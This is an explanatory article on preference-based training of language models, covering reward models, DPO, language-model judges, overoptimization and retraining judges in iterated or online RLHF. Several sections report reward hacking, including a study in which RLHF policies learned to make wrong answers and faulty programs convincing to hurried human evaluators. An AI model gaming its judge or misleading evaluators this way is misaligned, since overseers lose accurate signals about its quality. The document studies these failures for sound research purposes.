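# Can reward models be updated during preference-based training to overcome the limits of a fixed judge?

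## How does preference-based training work, and why is the judge usually frozen?

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers apply it after the model's initial training on large amounts of text. Qualities such as helpfulness or a suitable tone are hard to write down as a formula, but people can usually recognize them when comparing two answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous through ChatGPT. Researchers call the model in training the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions, which in this case are answers to prompts. The judge is whatever scores or ranks those answers during training.

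Training produces far too many answers for people to judge them all. In standard RLHF, people compare a limited set of answers in advance, and a network trained to predict their choices serves as the judge. Developers usually freeze this network, keeping its weights the same while the policy changes. Some researchers have tried updating it during training, hoping it will still judge accurately as the policy's answers become less like the ones people compared.

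### The three steps of RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides preference-based training into collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimizing the policy. Developers normally fine-tune the model on examples of good answers first. Without this fine-tuning, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with more questions about capitals instead of answering.

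**Collecting comparisons.** OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard example. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to rank sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so some 33,000 prompts produced many more comparisons. The labels were noisy, as two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time.

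**Fitting the reward model.** A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a new final layer, that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. To connect these numbers to human choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

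$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the two answers score 1.2 and 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$, or 69%, that a person prefers the first answer. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the choices people actually made. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Here it is 0.37 if the person chose the first answer and 1.17 if they chose the second, so a surprising label changes the network more.

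The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted all scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. They also tested how well the learned preferences carried over to other people. Their reward models predicted the choices of contractors who had supplied training data about 72% of the time, and of contractors who had not about 70% of the time.

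**Optimizing the policy.** The policy now answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People take no part in this step. The 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT used for it carried no human labels at all. Developers do not maximize the score alone, however. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right),$$

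where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer sampled from the policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a reference policy, normally the fine-tuned model from which this step began. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the reference. It averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference pays a penalty of 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. If the reward model gives that answer 1.2, it counts for only 0.9.

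The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this reason and adds that, without the penalty, the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues used the penalty to counter overoptimization, which is training past the point where higher scores mean better answers.

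A theoretical result makes the first of these reasons more exact. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, consider a reward model that learned from the answers of earlier policies and now scores those of the current one. They bound its error in estimating the policy's average reward:

$$\text{error} \;\le\; \sqrt{1 + \chi^2} \times \text{(typical error on the reward model's own training data)}.$$

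The "typical error" is a root mean square, and $\chi^2$ is another measure of the distance between two sets of answers. When the policy's answers are still distributed like those in the labeled data, $\chi^2$ is zero and the multiplier is 1. If the multiplier grows to 4, a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 guarantees only that the estimate is within 0.2 of the truth, though the actual error may be much smaller than this worst case. The bound also matches practice only loosely, because $\chi^2$ is more sensitive than KL divergence to answers that were rare in the labeled data, so a modest KL divergence does not ensure a modest multiplier. Still, the bound shows why distance from the labeled answers matters even when the reward model fits those answers well.

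*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that strengthening the KL penalty by raising $\beta$ limits the damage from a wrong reward model and also holds back the improvement that a correct one would bring. The penalty limits how much the policy can exploit the judge's errors but does not correct them.

### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the KL-penalized objective: its best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log\left[\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term is the same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels in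 the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, with no scoring of fresh answers along the way. This is far simpler to run. Yet the comparisons are as fixed as in ordinary RLHF, because the standard recipe labels pairs from the reference policy once and trains on that set. Unless developers gather new comparisons, no judgment ever reaches the answers that the policy has learned to give since. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, names this as one suspected reason why DPO tends to finish slightly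 behind reinforcement learning. Online versions of DPO sample new answers from the current policy and have a judge label them during training.

### Language models as judges

The judge can also be an ordinary language model prompted to compare answers, rather than a network that outputs a number. The model typically receives the user's question and two answers, with instructions to weigh qualities such as accuracy, relevance and depth, give a short explanation, and then choose one answer or declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) describes this format and two others, in which the model grades a single answer or grades with a correct solution for reference. Developers can use the verdicts to label pairs for DPO, to train a reward model, or directly as the reward.

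In their tests, GPT-4 agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the order of the answers also affected its verdicts. When the researchers swapped two very similar answers, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in only 65% of cases. They suggested judging each pair in both orders and counting a win only when the verdicts match. On math questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when the prompt included a reference solution.

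Those models are long out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The math result is still instructive because GPT-4's weights were the same in both conditions. Its verdicts improved because the prompt included information that had been missing.

Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and model labels is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that all the labels share.

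### Why developers freeze the judge

The most obvious reasons for freezing the judge are the cost and delay of human labels. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs roughly one dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a language model's judgment costs less than a cent. A typical contract with a labeling company runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and much of the early data may be unusable while the two sides work out what they want. Specialists in mathematics or programming must be booked weeks ahead. Reinforcement learning, however, updates the policy after every batch of answers. Chaudhari and colleagues call live human feedback during training impractical for this reason, and describe the reward model as a stand-in for it.

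This is a strong argument against waiting for human judgments at every step, but a much weaker one against updating the judge at all, since verdicts from a language model are cheap and immediate. It is less clear what those verdicts add.

A fixed target also makes reinforcement learning easier to run. Lambert notes that the field's standard methods treat the reward as a given part of the environment, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) holds both the reward model and the reference policy constant in the objective behind DPO. Some common algorithms train a second network to estimate the policy's expected reward, and treat an answer as good if its reward exceeds the estimate. If the judge changes, those estimates go out of date. A falling score may then mean that the answers got worse or that the judge got stricter, and developers cannot tell which from the training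 curve alone. A changing judge can still work, because the estimates already have to follow a changing policy, but it gives developers one more thing to stabilize.

A frozen judge also lets developers compare scores across training runs. A refitted reward model may shift every score up or down without changing any preference, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the differences between scores. Zheng and colleagues warn that prompted judges have a similar problem, since their grades for single answers are likely to fluctuate more than their pairwise verdicts when the underlying model changes. Their warning is about benchmarks, but the problem also applies to training. Developers can address it fairly easily by updating the judge that trains the policy and keeping another evaluator fixed for measurement.

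In practice, the judge is often frozen for only one round of training. Ouyang and colleagues noted that developers can collect comparisons of the latest policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them and optimize the policy again, which is now called iterated RLHF. However, most of their own comparisons came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning. By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training.

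### What "updating the judge" can mean

"Updating the judge" can mean that a company buys new human comparisons every few months, or that its model grades its own answers after every batch and trains on the grades. The phrase leaves open how often the judge changes, where the new information comes from, and who checks the result.

Whether updating can overcome the limits of a fixed judge depends mostly on where the new information comes from. In the Bradley-Terry example, suppose the reward model gives the first answer a 69% chance of being preferred, but people usually prefer the second. New human labels would mostly favor the second answer and pull the prediction down. If the reward model instead generates the labels by sampling from its own predicted probabilities, 69% of them favor the first answer, which matches its prediction, so the average correction is zero. If it always labels the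 answer it scores higher as the winner, training pushes the incorrect 69% prediction toward 100% without any new evidence.

Changing the judge more often would only speed up either process. Checking, however, can expose the mistake if it uses an outside check, which is evidence of quality that comes from neither the judge nor the policy, such as a human label, a known answer or a program test. To repair the mistake, developers have to feed that evidence back into training, so the check also becomes a source of training information.

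A model may judge better when it reasons at length before giving a verdict, or when it has a reference solution to compare against, as GPT-4 did on the math questions. Training the judge on those better verdicts could teach it something, even without new human labels. The example excludes this possibility because it assumes that the model labels answers with the same ability it uses to score them.

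## What do a finite set of human comparisons and a frozen judge limit?

A judge trained once on human comparisons can misjudge the policy's answers for three reasons. The answers may become unlike the ones people compared, the comparisons may be too few to teach the judge what people prefer, and some comparisons may be wrong because labelers disagree, hurry or are persuaded by mistaken answers. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Retraining on comparisons of newer answers addresses the first, but it doesn't correct a mistake that labelers keep making.

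### Staleness and the overoptimization curve

Measuring the harm from a frozen judge would normally require new human judgments at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of humans. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs, and recorded the gold score as they optimized policies against a proxy. Since the gold score defined what counted as a good answer, any gap between the two scores was the proxy's error.

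The experiments used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, and best-of-n sampling, which doesn't. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. This selection moves the output distribution away from the original policy by a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 6 nats when n is 1,000.

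Under both methods the gold score could rise, peak and then fall while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score well, with $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the initial policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the judge's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

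With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the slope of the reinforcement learning curve, $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$, reaches zero when $\ln d = \alpha/\beta - 1 = 1$. The peak is therefore at $d \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4, where the gain is 2.72 × (1 − 0.5), or 1.36. Further training reduces the gain until, at $d \approx 7.39$, a KL divergence of about 55, the policy is no better than when it started. A modestly better judge, with $\beta$ lowered to 0.4, moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 20 and raises the gain there to 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ under reinforcement learning, while $\alpha$ stayed roughly constant.

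This fall in true quality requires errors that get worse as answers become less like the labeled ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better among the labeled pairs, the reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so long after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores would only slow progress. Suppose each proxy score is the answer's true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high scores then favors high quality and lucky noise equally, so half of any rise in the score is a real gain in quality.

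Even the original policy can produce answers unlike the labeled ones. Best-of-n sampling only selects among that policy's answers, yet overoptimization still occurs. An answer that the reward model scores above 999 others is unusual enough that few like it appear among the labeled pairs.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and the size of the policy. The penalty made the policy stop earlier but did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on training settings. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy rose less than that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two sizes tested, this is weak evidence that larger policies do not exploit a judge sooner.

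DPO follows a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers instead of a gold score. DPO has no separate reward model to freeze, so the fixed comparisons seem enough to cause overoptimization. The exact formula probably matters less than the rise and fall, since a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

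It is unclear how closely Gao and colleagues' numbers match training on real human labels. Their gold and proxy models were both GPT-3-style networks and may have shared errors that people would not make, so the experiment may understate the problem. It also treats the gold labels as correct by definition, which leaves out labelers' mistakes.

### A frozen judge that stayed accurate

Some frozen judges remain reliable for as long as developers need them. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on math problems, using a frozen judge built on a 27-billion-parameter language model. The judge read each problem and the policy's answer, with no reference solution, and estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct.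 They fitted two numbers on 1,024 labeled answers from other models, then kept those numbers fixed.

The problems had known answers, so the researchers could check all 25,600 answers that the policy gave during training. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for the whole run. They did not see rewards climb while accuracy lagged behind, which would have indicated overoptimization. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key itself gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave 72.8%.

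This is good evidence that a frozen judge does not have to fail, but the conditions were favorable. The study covers one run of 100 steps with one small policy. The judge was about 15 times the policy's size, and Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a large judge would stay reliable longer. A math problem's final answer is also either right or wrong, whereas a judge of helpfulness or style has to predict what people like.

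A judge much stronger than the policy may have been enough to keep the gap flat, even without calibration. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested a judge built on the same language model that used its ordinary next-word probabilities. Its scores were 0.09 to 0.13 too low, about twice the calibrated judge's error, but its average reward did not rise faster than accuracy either. The policy trained with it reached 75.5%, too close to 76.8% for a single run to show a difference.

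The calibrated judge did worse on hard problems. When the researchers trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The policy still improved, to 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% with the answer key, though that difference is also within the noise. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labeled hard answers, which would itself be a small update to the judge using an outside check.

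### How much do more comparisons help?

A judge that had learned enough from the labeled answers could score unfamiliar ones well and would become outdated more slowly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more data improved all of them. More training on the same comparisons could not supply the information the reward models lacked. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, while a single pass over four times as many improved it substantially.

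The returns diminish quickly, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit on what any method can gain from $M$ comparisons. They assume that the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each answer has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a new prompt. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, its average gain in quality cannot exceed

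$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. Here the draws are the candidate answers for a new prompt. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which on average no more than $2pM$ are candidates. If $p$ is 0.01, a value chosen for illustration, and $K$ is large enough not to limit the gain, 30,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many allow at most 4.2, only about a sixth more. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithmic term, the limit stops rising and moving the policy further only adds to the risk of overoptimization, so the formula also gives a rough guide to how far to train.

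This model is crude because it treats the quality of each answer as independent of every other, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalize, which makes the experiments more persuasive than the derivation. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained much smaller reward models on them, and used these to choose among as many as 8,192 answers per prompt. The best gold score they could reach grew almost in proportion to $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The trend held for three sizes of reward model, and for the two they also tested with about a third of the labels reversed at random.

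At Lambert's estimate of about a dollar per human comparison, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons would cost about $5,400. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 would cost about $270,000, fifty times as much, and the fitted curve predicts about four-fifths as much improvement as the first step. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and it predicts equal improvement from the two steps. On either curve, developers have to multiply the number of comparisons to get each further improvement.

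The study's findings carry over to RLHF only to a limited extent because the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and because they fixed all the pairs in advance. Their theory also assumes that earlier results don't affect which answers are compared next. Choosing comparisons during training may be far more efficient. With simulated labelers, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) matched the results of 200,000 comparisons collected in advance with fewer than 20,000 collected during training.

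It also matters which comparisons developers collect. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained reward models on math solutions and found that, for a training set of a given size, more questions helped more than more solutions per question. The policy also trains on prompts, which carry no human judgments. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the researchers raised the share of newly collected training prompts from 10% to 20% or 50%. They took this as a sign that good prompts are scarce.

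Hou and colleagues also tested whether more computation could make up for a fixed judge. They trained more than 20 models, with policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters. The reward rose steadily over more than 200,000 prompts, but accuracy on math and programming tests improved early and then barely changed. Larger policies gained less from the same judge. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest.

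The judge was probably not the only thing limiting the gains from training. Using the same reward models to pick the best of several answers produced considerably larger gains than training did, so the training method was leaving some of the judge's information unused. Larger policies also start with higher accuracy and have less to gain. Since these 2024 results, reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in reasoning, mostly on problems where a program can check the answer. This suggests that learned judges were a large part of the problem, although training methods also improved over the same period.

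### When the labels are wrong

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues report 77% agreement in a separate group that had supplied no training data, and they cite an earlier text summarization project in which the researchers themselves agreed only 73% of the time. Carelessness does not fully explain this disagreement, because many pairs are close in quality or depend on taste.

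Combining several labelers' judgments removes some of this noise. In that earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single labelers agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority vote of three labelers did so 77% of the time. Independent errors would produce about the same increase. If every comparison has a better answer, and labelers and researchers each independently pick it 83% of the time, a single labeler would agree with a researcher on 72% of pairs and a majority of three would agree with a researcher on 78%.

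Averaging doesn't remove biases that labelers share, though, and these can even raise agreement. If all the labelers favor confident answers, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward confidence. The policy can then raise its score by sounding more confident without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this effect with human evaluators. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and readers had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In another, students had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests. RLHF raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but correctness barely improved. After RLHF, evaluators accepted 65% of wrong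 answers in one version of the reading task, up from 41%, and 48% of incorrect programs, up from 30%. Some of those programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The size of these effects is doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The policy received only the opening of the passage, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In those cases, the policy could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing. When they reran one version of the task with a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared.

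Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the prompts. They also accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. So the original experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers, but better evidence of what happens when a judge lacks the information to tell right from wrong. Such a judge can reward only how an argument sounds, and a person hurrying through a long passage is in a similar position.

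### Do human labels cap a model at human level?

If labelers can make the same mistakes, their judgment may limit how good the model can become. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, argues that superhuman agents need superhuman feedback, and that a judge trained on human preferences may limit a model to human-level performance.

Labelers only have to recognize a good answer, which is often easier than writing one. A reader can tell which of two explanations is clearer without being able to write either, and a programmer can see which of two programs runs faster. If the quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. People who can reliably compare answers can therefore steer a policy toward answers better than their own.

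The other reply is that a reward model pools many judgments, so it can be more reliable than the individual labelers. Aouad and colleagues prove a version of this for their simplified model. If the better answer is always more likely to win a noisy comparison, ranking answers by their share of wins comes ever closer to picking the true best as comparisons accumulate.

Both replies depend on people preferring the better answer more often than not. If 60% of hurried readers instead prefer a persuasive wrong answer, a majority of 101 such readers would choose it about 98% of the time, so pooling their judgments would make a common mistake nearly certain. The ceiling argument therefore holds wherever people systematically prefer the worse answer, whether or not the model is better than people at the task overall.

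Where that happens depends on how people judge as well as on how able they are. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, panels of three to five people with no time limit supplied the correct answers, so people could settle the questions that readers given three minutes got wrong. People who were not rushed wrote an average of 34 tests for each programming problem, while the evaluators wrote two or three simple ones. The limit in these experiments was the judgment of one person in a hurry, which is well below what people can do.

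None of these experiments tests the harder case of a task on which even patient experts with good tools would choose wrongly, because each needed a standard that the researchers could trust, whether a gold model, an answer key or a careful panel. Developers can address more ordinary mistakes by giving labelers more time, better tests or a reference solution. Fresh labels collected under the old conditions would update the judge on the policy's latest answers, but they would still contain the same kinds of human mistakes.

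## Does retraining the judge on fresh human labels remove the limits?

The most direct way to update a judge is to keep asking people to compare the policy's latest answers. Iterated RLHF does this in separate rounds. Many researchers use "online RLHF" only for a version that updates both the reward model and the policy after every small batch of labels, though some use the two names interchangeably.

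### Early experience with retraining

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this approach before it was applied to chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of clips of the agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. While they did this, the agent learned from the rewards that the reward model predicted, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. The researchers requested labels quickly at first and more slowly later, so that the reward model was useful early but could still adapt.

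To see whether timing mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with all the labels collected at the start. The number of labels stayed the same, at 700 for the robot tasks and, with minor exceptions, 5,500 for the games. A program supplied the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the labels contained no mistakes. The agents still did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers think this happened because the agents' behavior changed during training, so a reward model trained only on early clips captured just part of the true reward. This is unusually clear evidence of staleness, because neither the number of labels nor their quality changed.

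Anthropic later applied the same approach to a chatbot. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrained a 52-billion-parameter assistant roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and chose the more helpful of two replies. In each round, the researchers mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the researchers showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

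Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistant to one trained without the weekly updates. But it had also received about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two policies, each with its own reward model trained on 44,000 comparisons. One reward model's data came only from the initial model's answers. The other's was split evenly between the initial model, best-of-n sampling (usually n = 16) and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

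With the number of labels held fixed, then, comparisons of better answers were more useful. It is less clear how much of the benefit came from the weekly retraining. A third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling, which used a reward model trained only on the initial model's answers. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better.

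Meta did this on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five versions of a chatbot and more than 1.4 million human comparisons, which arrived in weekly batches. Meta collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before training the next. To watch for overoptimization, its researchers also scored the chatbot with a separate reward model trained on public data. These scores did not diverge from those of the reward model used in training, and the researchers suspected the regular updates were helping. Their explanation remains a guess without a comparison run that used a frozen reward model.

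Meta also found that a model can lose skills from one version to the next. For most versions, the researchers sampled many answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones. The third version, which learned only from the second version's answers, became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta said that adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, but gave no figures.

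How much retraining helps depends a good deal on how developers do it.

### What to keep and where to restart

Wolf and colleagues compared ways of running iterated RLHF, using a gold model in place of people. Each round had four steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labeled the better one.
2. The researchers combined the new comparisons with those from earlier rounds and trained a new reward model, always from the same starting network.
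3. They used this reward model alone or combined it with earlier ones.
4. They chose a starting point for the policy and trained it against the resulting judge for 6,000 steps.

The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 million or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion. Most configurations ran for four rounds with eight random seeds. The KL penalty was very weak, so little prevented a policy from exploiting its judge. With $\beta$ at 0.0001, a policy that had moved 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 from its reward.

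After one round, gold-model scores kept falling once policies had moved more than about 200 nats, and eventually dropped below zero. After four rounds, with the policy restarted each time, gold scores stayed positive even at that distance, whichever comparisons the researchers kept. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

Fresh comparisons helped even without additional data. A reward model trained only on the latest round prevented the collapse with 1,000 comparisons, no more than in the first round. Training on 1,000 comparisons sampled from all rounds did only slightly better, so pooling all the comparisons probably worked best mainly because it provided 4,000 of them by the fourth round. The experiment did not include a judge trained on 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, so it does not show how much quantity alone would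 help.

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways to combine all the reward models trained so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, these methods did no better overall than using the latest reward model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one came close to the results of pooling the data. Both require running every past reward model during training.

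**Where to restart the policy.** The safest choice was to return to the original fine-tuned model in every round. The alternatives follow from one formula for the policy's starting weights in round $k$:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}.$$

When $\eta$ is 1, each round starts from the previous round's final policy, while a smaller value starts it partway back. With $\eta = 1$, policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Smaller values brought steady improvement on average, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover.

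A better judge could not easily repair these policies because long training had narrowed the range of answers they gave. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the policy already sometimes produces, so if good answers have almost disappeared, even an accurate judge has few chances to reward them. New comparisons are also less informative when both answers are nearly the same.

Restarting avoids this trap and may also stop unwanted traits from building up, but it discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, so only the judge retains anything from them. For Llama 2, Meta compromised by restarting each version from the base model but fine-tuning it on the best answers sampled from the latest version, so the progress carried over through the data.

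Even in the best configuration, the gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Within each round, the reward model's scores resembled the gold model's while the policy's answers were similar to those just labeled, then diverged again as training continued. Further rounds are not guaranteed to remove the remaining overoptimization. Wolf and colleagues point to a theorem that repeated retraining converges if small changes in the judge cause only small changes in the policy's answers, but reinforcement learning often violates that condition.

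These were very small models with a few thousand error-free labels, so the exact number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger systems. Llama 2's reward models were still becoming more accurate as Meta added data, even after it had collected more than a million comparisons.

### Updating after every batch

If a judge becomes outdated within a round, shorter rounds should help. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison each. They compared four variants of RLHF.

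| Variant | Answers compared | Reward model | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | All from the original policy | Trained once | Trained once |
| Periodic | From the latest policy, in rounds of 25,600 comparisons | Retrained from its starting point on all comparisons so far | Restarted in each round |
| Online | Random pairs from the current policy, 64 comparisons at a time | Adjusted after each batch | Adjusted after each batch, never restarted |
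| Information-directed | Pairs chosen for their expected information, 64 at a time | As in online, plus a model of its uncertainty | As in online |

In the online variant, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the labeler compares two answers per prompt. The reward model learns from those 64 choices and then scores the other answers. The policy trains on the labeled pairs and on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. It then trains on another 64 prompts that receive no labels. The reward model thus applies what it learned from the labels to many answers that nobody compared. This step mattered, because the versions that Asghari and colleagues trained without a reward model did better than offline RLHF but worse than the online variant.

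For a pair of answers, the policy update makes answer $Y$ more or less likely according to the signal

$$p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the labeler prefers $Y$ to $Y'$. If $p$ is 0.7 and $\epsilon$ is zero, the signal is +0.2 for $Y$ and −0.2 for $Y'$. With $\epsilon$ at an illustrative 0.05, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15, so the update encourages the better answer more than it discourages the worse one.

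The researchers call $\epsilon$ an "affirmative nudge", and training was not stable without it. Performance improved for a while and then collapsed, even though new labels kept arriving. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided its effects, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Asghari and colleagues do not explain in detail why the nudge works. One plausible reason is that making an answer less likely does not determine which answers become more likely instead, and some may be worse.

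The update also includes a KL penalty that measures distance from a running average of the policy's recent weights rather than from a fixed reference, so the policy can move far from where it began as long as it doesn't move too quickly.

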